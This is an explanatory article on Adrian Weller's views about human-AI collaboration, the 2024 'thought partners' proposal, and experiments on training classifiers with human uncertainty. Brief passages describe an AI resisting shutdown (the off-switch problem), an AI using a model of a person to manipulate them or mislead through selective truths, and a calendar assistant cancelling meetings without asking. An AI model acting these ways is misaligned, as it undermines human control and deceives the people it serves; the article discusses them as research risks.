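# Adrian Weller on human-AI collaboration and AI as a thought partner

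## Who Adrian Weller is and what he has said about AI and human judgment

Adrian Weller is a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies when people can trust AI systems and what would justify that trust. He has a mathematics degree from Cambridge and a doctorate in computer science from Columbia University. Before he took up his research posts, he spent many years in trading at investment banks and hedge funds, according to *In tech we trust?*, a University of Cambridge magazine article about his research. His university biography says he is currently Director of Research in Machine Learning at Cambridge, directs the Trust and Society programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and heads Safe and Ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. He has also advised governments. A longer university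 profile, *Adrian Weller*, mentions his involvement with the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and a UNESCO expert group on AI ethics, as well as the MBE (a British honour) he received in 2022 for services to digital innovation.

Weller has co-written nearly all his research on how people and AI systems work together. One of his co-authors, Katherine Collins, was his student. Collins (2022) names Weller and Umang Bhatt as supervisors of the master's dissertation *Improving Machine Learning Systems by Eliciting and Incorporating Additional Human Knowledge*. The statements he has made alone come mostly from 2017 and 2018 and are more about trust and accountability than collaboration.

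### Replacing a decision-maker and complementing one

AI can replace a human decision-maker or complement one. A bank can let a lending algorithm approve and refuse loans without human review, or it can pass the algorithm's estimate to a loan officer who may know something about the applicant that is missing from the data. Nick Jennings, a professor of AI who gave evidence alongside Weller to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2017) inquiry, considered it central whether algorithms advise people or make the decisions themselves.

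The loan officer is a human in the loop, a term for anyone who supplies labels, corrections or decisions while an AI system learns or runs. A radiologist who corrects a program's reading of a chest X-ray before it goes into the patient's file is in the loop, but the term also covers one who signs every reading without looking.

Complementarity is a higher standard, met only when a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. Suppose a doctor reads 80 of 100 scans correctly and a program reads 85 of them correctly. If the program's 15 mistakes all fall among the doctor's 20, no way of choosing between their readings can beat 85. If they never misread the same scan, at least one reading is always right, and somebody who always knew which to believe would score 100. Most real pairs will fall somewhere in between, and the hard part is knowing which reading to believe.

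Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the judgment is right, helps with that. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of them. When the doctor and the program are both well calibrated, they can go with whichever is more confident about a given scan. If the doctor claims total certainty about every scan, including the 20 wrong ones, that rule is useless. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), a study in which Weller had no part, relies on the same idea. It reports that combining human judgments with those of one or more machines consistently improved the team's performance.

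The opposite outcome is over-reliance, which is accepting an AI system's output when one's own judgment would have been better. A border guard who can see that a traveller is harmless, but detains them because the risk score is high, is over-relying on the score. Louise Amoore, a geographer at Durham University, brought up border guards at the same parliamentary hearing. She also described cancer doctors who receive a score, such as an 85% chance that one treatment will work better, and worry that they can't see how the model produced it. Her research suggested that such scores make it harder for a person to decide "against the grain of the algorithm". A person who can't go against the score adds nothing to it, but this difficulty alone doesn't prove over-reliance, since the score is sometimes right and the doctor should follow it.

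Weller made his most direct comments on human judgment on 14 November 2017, in a reply about the border guard to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. He said people can exercise "some common sense and wise, broad judgment", which was difficult for algorithms at the time. He added that people can also be "a little bit arbitrary", somewhat biased and very hard to understand. He concluded only that algorithms bring advantages as well as concerns. He didn't go on to say that people and algorithms could complement each other, though there is room for that if each has strengths the other lacks.

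Later in the session, Weller gave an example that fits the complementary view rather well. A bank might lend only to people whom its algorithm rates at least 98% likely to repay. An applicant from a group with few past borrowers may be very likely to repay, but the algorithm will never rate them that high because it has too little data on the group. Weller offered this as a subtle source of unfairness. A loan officer who could see why the algorithm's estimate was uncertain, and could find out more, would be useful in such a case.

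### Who answers for a decision, and who can challenge it

Weller's fullest solo statement is his *Elson Ethics Lecture*, given at St George's Chapel, Windsor, on 26 September 2018. He started from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who asks for competence, honesty and reliability in the people we trust, and asked what the equivalent would be for AI systems. Before going further, he limited the comparison by saying that "AI tools are never ultimately responsible for anything." A person always puts the tool into use, and that person must answer for it if something goes wrong.

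He returned to this in the question session, after an audience member asked whether a machine could get through 18 years of human upbringing in less time. Weller said that perhaps we should think of a learning algorithm as a child, or as an animal whose owner stays responsible for it while it learns. Either way, he opposed giving algorithms legal or moral personhood, because it would give whoever deployed one the excuse that "my algorithm did it". He also thought it could make sense to hold algorithms to a higher standard than people, because a program can repeat a mistake thousands or millions of times, while a driver makes a terrible choice once.

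A year earlier he had been less definite. When an MP asked who should be accountable for a faulty system, Weller told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the answer would very likely differ from case to case. The law already has ways to divide blame between a car maker and a brake maker. He said the new problem was that learning algorithms do things their makers find very difficult to foresee, so strict liability (liability without proof of fault) might suit some settings. The two positions are compatible, but only the later one makes whoever deploys the system accountable by default.

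None of this requires a person to make the decision. A bank could fully automate its lending and still accept the blame for every bad refusal. Weller's demand for explanations comes closer to giving people a part in the decision. He told the Windsor audience that if an algorithm determined he should go to jail for six years, he would want to know how it reached that result and whether it had followed proper process, in a form that let him dispute the result. He distinguished this from what a developer needs to fix a system and what an investigator needs after a driverless car crashes. The investigator might need a full recording of the last few seconds, as with an aircraft's black box.

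Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at the Oxford Internet Institute who followed Weller's panel at the 2017 hearing, gave an example of an explanation that a person could use. A bank tells an applicant that it refused them because their income was £30,000, and that it would have said yes at £45,000. The applicant can then point out that the income figure is wrong, or work out what to change before applying again, without anyone having to examine the model's inner workings. But the explanation is of little use unless someone at the bank can hear the objection and reverse the decision.

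### Explanations that manipulate, and transparency as a means

Weller runs projects on transparency, yet he is wary of explanations. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) lists eight purposes an explanation can serve and distinguishes its audience from its beneficiary. A prisoner who learns the reasons for a parole decision is both. When an online shop explains a recommendation to a customer, the beneficiary is the shop, which wants a sale. He gave MPs and the Windsor audience a similar example, in which a bookseller says it recommends one book because you bought another. The real calculation is far more complicated, and the seller has chosen the explanation to get you to click.

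In the lecture he backed this up with a psychology experiment from the 1970s, in which researchers tried to push into a queue for a library photocopier. When they gave no reason, 60% of people let them in. That rose to 94% when they gave a real reason, that they were in a rush, and 93% when they gave an empty one, that they needed to make copies. The percentages won't carry over from small favours between strangers to a doctor reading a risk score. But if the mere form of an explanation makes people go along, adding explanations to an AI system could still increase over-reliance on it.

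Weller's remedy is "faithful" explanations, which convey how the system really works and hide nothing important. He admitted that faithfulness is hard to define. It may also not be enough, since he pointed out in the 2017 paper that a company with many faithful explanations to choose from can pick the one that suits it. He cited the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's work on how people make up reasons for their actions after the fact, often without knowing it, and said we should try to expect more of algorithms than of people.

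Faithful information can still leave everyone worse off. Weller's example, which he credits to Frank Kelly, is a traffic puzzle called Braess's paradox. Six cars travel from S to T, through either U or V. Each route has one road where the delay is ten times the number of cars on it and one where the delay is 50 plus the number of cars. Three cars take each route, and every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 units of time. Then all the drivers learn of a short road from U to V, with a delay of 10 plus the number of cars. The first driver to use it takes 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, so others follow. They settle with two cars on each of the three possible routes, and every trip now takes 92.

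So Weller sometimes sees transparency as a means to an end, which has to be justified by what it achieves. His best-known illustration is about driverless cars. In the lecture, he asked whether we would rather have cars whose workings we understand and which kill 100,000 people a year, or cars we don't fully understand which kill 1,000. The figures are only for illustration. The 2017 paper poses the same question without numbers and suggests putting the cars through safety tests like those for aircraft autopilots. According to the paper, if the cars pass and accidents are extremely rare in practice, it may make sense to go ahead without full transparency.

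The choice is easy because it assumes we know the opaque car will kill only 1,000. Another example from the same lecture shows why that is a lot to assume. A program for telling huskies from wolves had learned to detect snow, because almost all the wolf photographs in its training data had snow in them. It would have done very well on test photographs from the same collection. A tool that marked the part of the picture behind the program's answer revealed the problem. Weller told the story to show why such tools are useful. Similarly, where the road differs from the test track, examining how an automated car makes its decisions may be how one finds out whether it is safe.

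### Where he accepts machines on their own

In his car comparison, Weller was content to remove the human driver entirely if fewer people died, and he has said something similar about trading, his old profession. He recalled in the University of Cambridge article that markets once ran on people shouting in trading pits. He said computers now do most of the work and typically do it better, which he considers good for society.

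The article then describes the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading algorithms reacted to an unusually large sell order and nearly a trillion dollars vanished from US stock markets in 36 minutes. The journalist, not Weller, remarks that cutting humans out of the loop can have unintended consequences. Weller said that as more AI agents operate in the world, "they may interact in ways that are hard to predict", but he did not say that a human trader should have been watching.

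Weller wanted people to keep the power to stop a machine. At the end of the Windsor session, the interviewer played the scene from the film *2001* in which the computer HAL refuses an order, and Weller explained the off-switch problem. A sufficiently capable system with any goal will work out that it can't achieve the goal while switched off, so it will probably try to stop you from switching it off. One idea that seemed quite effective to him was to make sure the system never becomes too confident about what its user wants. Because it is uncertain, it concludes that it has misunderstood the user when they reach for the switch, and lets them turn it off.

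Some of what he told that audience is now out of date. He showed them a program that captioned a photograph of a near plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac, and a French translation that lost the difference between "his car" and "her car". He said that AI was very far from common-sense reasoning and that nobody knew how to give a machine all the abilities of a one-year-old. As of late 2026, general-purpose AI models can discuss photographs, translate whole passages in context and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This weakens any case for human judgment that depends on machines lacking common sense, as his 2017 contrast partly did. It doesn't weaken his case for accountability, which never depended on what machines could do.

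### How directly he has said that AI should complement people

In the parliamentary evidence, the lecture and the magazine article, Weller never says outright that AI should complement human judgment. He says that people and algorithms have different strengths, that a person must answer for what a tool does, and that the people affected need explanations they can use. These views are compatible with leaving many decisions to machines, as his examples of cars and markets show. He seems to care most about human involvement in decisions that somebody must be able to challenge, such as sentencing or lending, and least where a result such as road deaths can settle whether to use a machine. This distinction is an inference, and he does not state it explicitly.

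The later evidence comes from work Weller did with others. The University of Cambridge's *How sure is sure?*, a news item of 10 August 2023, covers an experiment by Collins, Weller and seven others on training AI with people's uncertainty. Its quotations come from Collins and another co-author, Matthew Barker, not Weller. Collins said that researchers need to work out when to trust a model, when to trust a human, and why, which is the same problem as that of the doctor and the program. The explicit argument that AI should work alongside human thinking comes in a 2024 paper on AI systems as "thought partners", which Weller co-authored.

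## The argument for AI systems as thought partners

In October 2024, thirteen researchers in computer science and cognitive science published a perspective in *Nature Human Behaviour*. A perspective is an article that argues for a position without reporting a new experiment. Katherine Collins was one of five lead authors, and Weller shared the senior role with Vikash Mansinghka, Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths.

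Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Building machines that learn and think with people* that AI systems could become "thought partners", their term for any person or AI system that works with someone to advance some part of their thinking. A calculator isn't a thought partner because, although people have beliefs about what it does, it holds no information about them. It gives a child and an accountant the same answer, while a thought partner would have a model of each of them and help them differently.

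### Three requirements and five modes

The authors sum up what they want as "You understand me", "I understand you" and "We understand the world". To understand a person, a system has to work out their goals, plans, limitations and beliefs, including false beliefs. Suppose a programmer runs a command to remove a file from a shared project, without realising that the command also deletes it from their own disk. An assistant that merely confirms the file is gone fails to address the programmer's false belief that their own copy is safe.

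For people to understand the system, it has to act and communicate in ways they can easily follow. Weller asked for something similar in 2018, when he said that if an algorithm determined his prison sentence, he would want to know how. But he was talking then about people subject to a decision, not people working with the system to reach one.

Understanding the world requires both accuracy and a picture of the task that both sides share. Two good cooks with different dishes in mind will still get in each other's way. The authors want the partnership to achieve more than the sum of its parts, which is at least as demanding as complementarity.

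Collins and colleagues describe five modes of joint thinking, and don't claim that the list is complete.

| Mode | What it includes | What was still hard in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Joint decisions, help with a task | Inferring the other's goal reliably |
| Learning | Solving problems together, finding gaps in knowledge | Setting problems of the right difficulty |
| Deliberation | Debate, critical review, reaching consensus | Keeping opinions diverse, making reasoning checkable |
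| Sense-making | Explanation, visualisation, data analysis | Coping with ever more data and staying true to it |
| Creation and ideation | Co-design, brainstorming, criticism of ideas | Producing varied ideas in a consistent style |

### Why the authors want explicit models

The authors doubt that the understanding such a partner needs will emerge just from training ever larger language models on more text and human feedback. They think language models mimic human behaviour accurately without robustly simulating human thought, and that abilities gained as a by-product of other training may be brittle. They would rather engineer the three requirements directly, by giving the system explicit models of the person, the task and the world. An explicit model has parts that a designer can name and inspect, such as a list of the person's possible goals with a probability for each. Language models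 would be one component among several in this design.

The authors prefer to update these models with Bayesian inference. It gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to its prior (how likely the hypothesis was beforehand) multiplied by its likelihood (how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true).

Collins and colleagues illustrate this with cooking. Someone asks a helper to prepare the vegetables while they knead the dough, and the right way to prepare them depends on the dish. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration and don't come from the paper. Suppose the helper starts out thinking that pizza and salad are equally likely, at 0.5 each. A cook who is making pizza would make this request with probability 0.8. For a salad the figure is 0.1, since few people knead dough for one, though they might want bread on the side. Then:

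P(pizza | request) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

The helper can now slice peppers for a pizza with some confidence. The remaining 0.11 is a reason to start with tomatoes, which would suit either dish. But the calculation covers only the dishes on the list, so if the cook is making dumplings, the helper will still arrive at 0.89 for pizza.

The authors recognise that people carry out such calculations imperfectly, and favour "resource rationality", the idea that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, and make predictable mistakes as a result. A partner that modelled those limits could anticipate the mistakes.

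### Three systems built this way

The article's case studies include three systems that some of its thirteen authors had already helped to build. Weller worked on one, WatChat, which explains why code behaves unexpectedly. For example, a programmer might want to know why adding two empty lists in JavaScript produces an empty piece of text instead of the empty list they expected.

For *WatChat*, Chandra, Collins and colleagues (2024) wrote an interpreter for part of JavaScript with 32 switches, each of which introduces one misconception a programmer might have. WatChat searches the 2³² possible combinations, about 4.3 billion, in milliseconds to find the most plausible set of misconceptions that would lead someone to expect a different result. It then corrects only those misconceptions. If several explanations fit equally well, it first asks what the programmer expected. A second version does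 the same for Git, a tool that tracks changes to files.

The team compared WatChat with 25 people, who wrote 200 explanations, and with GPT-4, which produced 55. Four of the researchers graded all the explanations without knowing the source. They found errors in 35% of GPT-4's explanations, 6% of the human ones and none of WatChat's. GPT-4's explanations were also long-winded, averaging about 1,340 characters, while those from people and from WatChat averaged fewer than 300. In one test, the researchers changed what the programmer had expected the same code to do. People and WatChat switched to a different explanation, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the same one.

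WatChat's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the system can only assemble explanations from statements its makers already know to be correct. They also had to list the misconceptions by hand, and the human explanations revealed one they had missed (adding it took about ten minutes). GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the team did not try to improve its prompt. Most importantly, they had not yet tested whether WatChat's explanations cleared up anyone's confusion.

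CLIPS is closer to the cooking example. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues described it in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024). Weller was not among them, though he had co-written a related workshop paper, *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023). CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan for themselves and the assistant, and that an instruction sums up part of it. For each possible goal, it works out such a plan and checks how well the plan fits what the person has done. A language model then estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to give that instruction. CLIPS uses Bayes' rule to combine these results and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals. When a person in a simulated home sets out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", CLIPS infers that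 they want three of each.

CLIPS doesn't use its own behaviour as evidence about the person's goal. If it did, it could infer that nobody needed its help just because it hadn't moved yet.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems and may need help with keys and doors. On average, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for 100 human participants. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, gave it 0.29, hardly better than the 0.25 that comes from treating all four gems as equally likely. The researchers suspect that the spatial reasoning was too hard for GPT-4V. But CLIPS considers every possible goal in turn, and its makers say this approach stops working once there are too many goals, plans and commands.

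The storytelling system in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the same reasoning in reverse. Planning means choosing actions to reach a goal, and inverse planning means inferring a goal from someone's actions, as CLIPS does. Inverse inverse planning means choosing a character's actions so that the audience will infer a particular goal. The animations feature a robot and a walking cube of cheese that wants to reach a coloured tile. A robot that only plans to help may do nothing, because the cheese is getting there on its own, and only 6% of viewers thought that such robots were helping. The system instead looks for an animation that would convince a simulated viewer that the robot is helping. The robot pushes the cheese onto its tile and steps back, and 73% of viewers recognised this kind of animation as helping.

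Collins and colleagues also want thought partners for doctors, but they acknowledge that no medical system had yet met their requirements. Language models were already doing well on medical assessments in 2024, but the authors weren't convinced that these models understood the underlying biology or a doctor's limitations, or that doctors could understand the models.

### Rules around the partner, and three risks

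A good AI thought partner can still do harm in a badly organised workplace, so the authors also want people to design the rules and workflow around it. A hospital, for instance, might require doctors to record their own reading of a scan before they see the system's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) takes up the thought-partner idea and warns that a human in the loop doesn't ensure good decisions, so designers have to engineer how the person and the system work together.

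*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a report from researchers who study autonomous agents, describes how an assistant that manages someone's calendar can fail. An assistant that asks permission for every change is hardly worth having, but one that cancels an important meeting without asking has overstepped. Handing the decision back to the person doesn't help much if they lack the time or background to make it.

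One of the three risks that Collins and colleagues name concerns reliance and access. People may depend too heavily on their AI thought partners, and some people may not get one. Later studies by Weller and others measure how AI help affects the people who use it.

Another risk is that people will treat machines as human, though some users seem to want help with thinking but not a relationship. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), participants from a large technology company wanted AI to be a "proactive thought partner" and also wanted to avoid the social effort of dealing with a person. They work with this technology, so they may not be typical.

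The third risk is misalignment, which includes using a model of a person to manipulate them. The storytelling researchers demonstrated a harmless version of this. They animated a hopping figure that mimed the effort of dragging a heavy box while dragging a light one. When they showed it beside a figure dragging a box five times as heavy, 69% of the 35 viewers thought the mime's box was heavier. The program predicted what viewers would infer and used that to steer them to a false conclusion. A partner that uses the same method to make itself clear could also use it to mislead. It could do so without lying, since, as Mirsky and colleagues point out, choosing which true facts to disclose can be enough to change someone's decision. Better models of people, which are the authors' first requirement, therefore make this risk worse.

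### How the case for explicit models has held up

Some of the argument's appeal comes from the idea that people think in a roughly Bayesian way, using structured models. The authors concede that some cognitive scientists disagree, but reply that the methods are useful for engineering anyway. Griffiths, one of the senior authors, has since complicated this account of how people think. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), he, Lake and colleagues point out that modern neural networks can combine ideas in new ways, produce original sentences and learn from a few examples. Researchers used to cite these abilities as evidence that human minds work with symbols, as logic and grammar do. Griffiths and his co-authors think the abilities no longer support that conclusion, though symbols remain useful for describing the problems that minds have to solve. They also report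 that training can give a neural network Bayesian priors. If so, a good partner could reason in a Bayesian way without anyone writing the model by hand.

Writing it by hand also keeps these systems small. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) criticises Bayesian approaches for relying on goals that a designer specifies in advance, which makes them hard to apply to open-ended instructions, as in the dumpling problem. CLIPS only partly avoids this. Its language model can score any sentence, but its designers still supply the possible goals.

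Language models have since improved greatly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, 2026) tested whether they follow Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs during a conversation, and found that they generally don't. But with modern reasoning abilities and the means to run code, they did much better and could closely approximate answers that have no exact formula. The failures support the 2024 argument, but the successes are harder to classify because a language model that writes a program to calculate probabilities has arguably built its own explicit model.

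Leading models also appear to miss some of what their users are thinking. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) tested three on predicting a user's next message. When the researchers gave the models notes on what the user had been thinking, the average similarity between the predicted and real messages rose from 21.6 to 30.6. This shows that knowing a user's thoughts helps predict their next message, but not that an explicit model could infer those thoughts.

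The most useful comparison is *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers considered explicit Bayesian methods too slow for helping people in real time, so they trained small language models to do something similar in a single step. From a person's actions, the model lists their possible goals with a probability for each. In training, it gets a higher reward if those goals would make the person's actions likely. The researchers then measured how much faster people or simulated people finished a task with its help.

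| Helper | Grid puzzle | Simulated household | Household task with 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 model, untrained | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Small Qwen3 model with MindZero training | 23.0% | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% | not included |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% | 23.4% |

In the grid puzzle, the large models' guesses about the goal kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction. In the household, Gemini-3-Flash did about as well as MindZero, even without special training. It did slightly better with real people, but twelve participants are too few to show whether the difference was due to chance. The researchers also switched off the large models' extended reasoning to save time, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. The training helped the small model a great deal, but the results don't show that general-purpose models need it.

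MindZero does support one part of the Bayesian case. A helper apparently does better if it keeps track of several possible goals, whether or not it runs an explicit Bayesian calculation. When the researchers made the small model commit to a single guess, its speedup in the simulated household fell from 19.1% to 10.3%. When they removed the part of the reward that discouraged early certainty, the speedup fell to 5.2%.

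Other researchers now combine the two approaches. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model to imitate a Bayesian program, and in one version the model writes down its beliefs before it acts. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) keeps the Bayesian structure and uses a language model to fill it in, by predicting what a person would do under each possible goal and comparing that with what the person did. Mirsky and colleagues similarly recommend that a language model propose interpretations of a person while an explicit record tracks the evidence and uncertainty behind them. They caution that any guarantees can fail if the language model misinterprets what someone said.

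The 2024 paper was probably right that a partner should keep track of several possibilities about a person and revise them. Later evidence gives less support to the idea that designers must build this in by hand. But users can inspect and correct an explicit record, which is an advantage that measurements of speedup don't capture. If an assistant has wrongly recorded that someone likes early meetings, that person can find the entry and delete it. This is close to Weller's 2018 call for explanations that people could dispute.

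### Partnerships that last for years

Most of these tests involve a single short task. In *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines* (2026), Collins, Lionel Wong, Tenenbaum and Judith Fan ask what it would take for a partnership to last months or years. Weller isn't an author, though they thank him for conversations on the subject. They acknowledge the limits of the cognitive models that the 2024 argument relies on. Models of other minds cover only a few beliefs or goals over a short time. Models of communication usually choose from a fixed set of phrases, whereas close colleagues invent their own vocabulary. Models of joint action typically aim to finish one task as fast as possible, but people also stay in a partnership because it is fair or fun, or because it teaches them something. A mentor may want to help a junior colleague without embarrassing them for needing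 help, which requires thinking about what the colleague believes the mentor thinks of them.

The four authors also see a tension between understanding a partner and benefiting from one. An AI system that is easy to predict may have little to add, like a mathematics assistant that lists theorems the student already knows. A system built only to make up for the student's weaknesses might give a proof they can't follow. The authors think a good system may have to sacrifice some of one quality to get more of the other, although Collins and her co-authors had asked for both in 2024.

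Even a system with the right balance might not deserve to be called a partner. The four authors suggest, but leave open, that human partnerships may depend on each person believing that the other has a mind of their own and has chosen to keep working together. If so, people could have a full partnership with an AI system only by thinking of it as a person, which is close to the mistake the 2024 article warned about. Weller opposed legal and moral personhood for algorithms in 2018. The 2024 definition fits that position better because it requires only that a partner help advance someone's thinking.

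## Experiments on training AI with people's uncertainty

In 2022 and 2023, before they argued for thought partners, Collins, Weller and others studied a narrower question, whether an AI system does better when the people who teach or correct it can state how unsure they are. The systems were small image classifiers, far simpler than today's general-purpose models. But the experiments tested an idea that the later argument relies on, that a machine can make good use of beliefs a person is unsure of.

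### Probabilities instead of votes

Most training data for image recognition consist of hard labels, which assign an example wholly to one class. A soft label spreads probability over several classes. Researchers usually make soft labels by collecting hard labels from many people and counting them as votes. CIFAR-10H, a dataset that Griffiths helped to build, has about 51 votes for each of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. If M people vote on a picture, the probability of class k is:

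P(k) = (number of votes for k) / M

Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked each annotator for probabilities and averaged those instead:

P(k) = (p₁(k) + p₂(k) + … + p_M(k)) / M

Here p₁(k) is the probability that the first annotator gives to class k, and so on. The two formulas give the same result if everybody is certain. But suppose every annotator is 51% sure that a picture shows a cat and 49% sure that it shows a dog. They all vote for the cat, so the votes give a 100% probability of a cat, and adding more annotators like them wouldn't change that. Averaging their probabilities gives 51% cat and 49% dog.

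Because typing in ten probabilities for every picture would be tedious, the annotators gave only the most likely class with its probability, a second class if they wished, and any classes that the picture definitely didn't show. Someone who answers 70% truck and 20% automobile leaves 10% unassigned. The researchers tried two ways of spreading the remainder. One divides it equally among the other eight classes, at 1.25% each, which makes a frog as likely as a ship. The other, which they call clamping, divides it only among the classes the annotator hasn't ruled out. If the annotator ruled out all six animals, airplane and ship get 5% each.

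To create a dataset called CIFAR-10S, the team recruited 248 people online to label 1,000 of the CIFAR-10H pictures, mostly ones on which the original voters had disagreed. About six people labeled each picture. The team asked them to consider how 100 other people might respond, so their answers probably mix their own doubt with a guess about how much others would disagree.

They then trained three kinds of neural network on 7,000 pictures, changing the labels on 900 of them and keeping the original hard labels on the rest. They measured accuracy by cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives little probability to the classes that people chose, instead of counting right answers. They also measured calibration error, and the model's loss after an attack that alters each pixel slightly to mislead it. Lower is better for all three. They tested the models on 3,000 other pictures, with the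 CIFAR-10H votes as the standard.

| Labels used in training | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 2.026 | 0.277 | 15.5 |
| Votes from about 51 people, averaged | 1.325 | 0.201 | 8.8 |
| Probabilities from about 6 people, averaged | 1.369 | 0.203 | 8.9 |
| Votes from about 51 people, one person at a time | 1.293 | 0.194 | 8.6 |
| Probabilities from about 6 people, one person at a time | 1.281 | 0.184 | 8.4 |
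| Hard labels with automatic smoothing | 1.368 | 0.175 | 7.0 |

Probabilities from six people worked about as well as votes from 51, and both were much better than hard labels. The benefit was clearest with one annotator per picture, where loss under attack was 12.6 with probabilities and 19.2 with a vote. This could matter when few people can provide labels, for example when they must come from specialist doctors or from a visually impaired person teaching a program to recognise particular objects.

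The last row of the table shows that label smoothing beat people's probabilities on calibration and on resistance to attack. Label smoothing takes a little probability away from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all ten classes, without any human help. The comparison isn't quite fair, because smoothing softened all 7,000 labels and the annotators had softened only 900. When the researchers used the CIFAR-10S probabilities as the standard instead, smoothing no longer came out ahead, though they had only 100 pictures for that test.

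How much the annotators' exact probabilities helped is also unclear. The researchers recalculated the labels as if each annotator had only picked two classes and given them equal probability. Cross-entropy rose from 1.281 to 1.300, while calibration error fell from 0.184 to 0.180. Collins, Bhatt and Weller conclude that the probabilities provide a useful signal, but differences this small could be due to chance.

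The method needs fewer annotators but doesn't save time. An annotator took a median of 32 seconds to give probabilities for a picture, so six annotators took about 192 seconds. A CIFAR-10H voter took about 1.8 seconds, so 51 voters took about 92 seconds, not counting their training. A single annotator did much better than a single voter, but used enough time for about 18 votes. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't clear whether their labels have an advantage once time is taken into account. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) tries to reduce the annotation effort by adding just one extra piece of information to each hard label.

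A related experiment found that training on human judgments can make a model worse unless the labels also reflect people's confidence. Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, studied mixup, a standard technique that trains a model on blends of two images and labels each blend with its mixing proportions. People don't always perceive those proportions. They judged one half-and-half blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird. The team asked 81 people to estimate the proportions in 2,070 blends and state their confidence. Training on the estimates alone gave a cross-entropy of 1.78, worse than the 1.65 from standard mixup labels. Softening each label to reflect the stated confidence lowered this to 1.48. The team then fitted curves to the estimates to label any number of new blends automatically. This version ignored confidence and did no better than standard mixup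 (1.16 against 1.15).

### Corrections from people who are unsure

People can also correct a model while they are using it. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied what happens when they are unsure of the correction. This is the experiment that the university reported under the headline *How sure is sure?*

A concept-based model first predicts features that people can name, called concepts, and then predicts its answer from them. For a chest X-ray, the concepts might include a fracture and a lung lesion. Suppose the model gives the fracture a probability of 0.1, but a radiologist can see one. The radiologist replaces 0.1 with 1, and the model predicts its answer again using the new value. This replacement is called an intervention. Earlier research typically assumed that the person was always right and certain. Collins and colleagues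 also allowed values between 0 and 1, such as 0.7, so that people could express uncertainty.

The researchers first simulated uncertainty. In one test, each example is a row of ten handwritten digits, all zeros or ones, and the model has to add them up. Each digit is a concept. A setting called δ controls the uncertainty. When δ is 0.4, the value given for a true 1 falls at random between 0.6 and 1, and the researchers blend some of a 0 into the picture to match. Models trained only on values without uncertainty gained much less from interventions as δ rose. The same happened with chest X-rays. Training on uncertain values reduced this problem, even when the level of uncertainty in training differed from the level in use, but too much uncertainty in training made the models worse.

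Real doubt was harder to work with. CUB, a widely used collection of bird photographs, records whether annotators were guessing, probably right or definitely right about features such as wing colour. The researchers had to convert these ratings into numbers for the model, and the number they chose for "probably" sometimes changed its accuracy dramatically. They also had to assume what the doubt was about. Someone who says a beak is probably dagger-shaped may wonder whether it is pointed but be sure that it isn't round.

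The team built UElic, an interface in which people select the plausible values of a feature and drag a bar to show the probability of each. Using UElic, 89 people described 28 features of each of two birds. The team released the resulting 4,984 annotations as a dataset called CUB-S.

Most of the annotators appeared well calibrated, but easy cases made them look better than they were, since it takes little skill to give a purple wing a probability of 0%. They tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. They rarely selected "buff", an obscure colour, even when it was appropriate, and they often rounded up to 100%. The interface may be partly to blame, because its bars started at 50, which was a very common answer. The answers treated as correct were also only approximate, because they came from averages for the species, and the wing may be hidden in a particular photograph.

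When the researchers used these annotations as interventions, some corrected the models' wrong answers, but others made right answers wrong. This happened even with an unrealistic procedure that knew the correct species and what the person would reply, and always chose the remaining feature that would help most. The pictures were hard, as the researchers had picked about half of them from those the models got wrong. Training on the older "guessing" and "probably" labels reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When a right answer became wrong, the model had relied too much on a person's judgment, which is the reverse of a person relying too much on a machine.

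In a 2025 doctoral thesis that Weller supervised, *The Study and Design of Human-AI Thought Partnerships*, Collins reports that these models still fell short in using uncertain feedback. Collins also describes a trade-off in what to ask people, since asking about too many alternatives can weaken the signal, while asking too coarse a question makes the results brittle.

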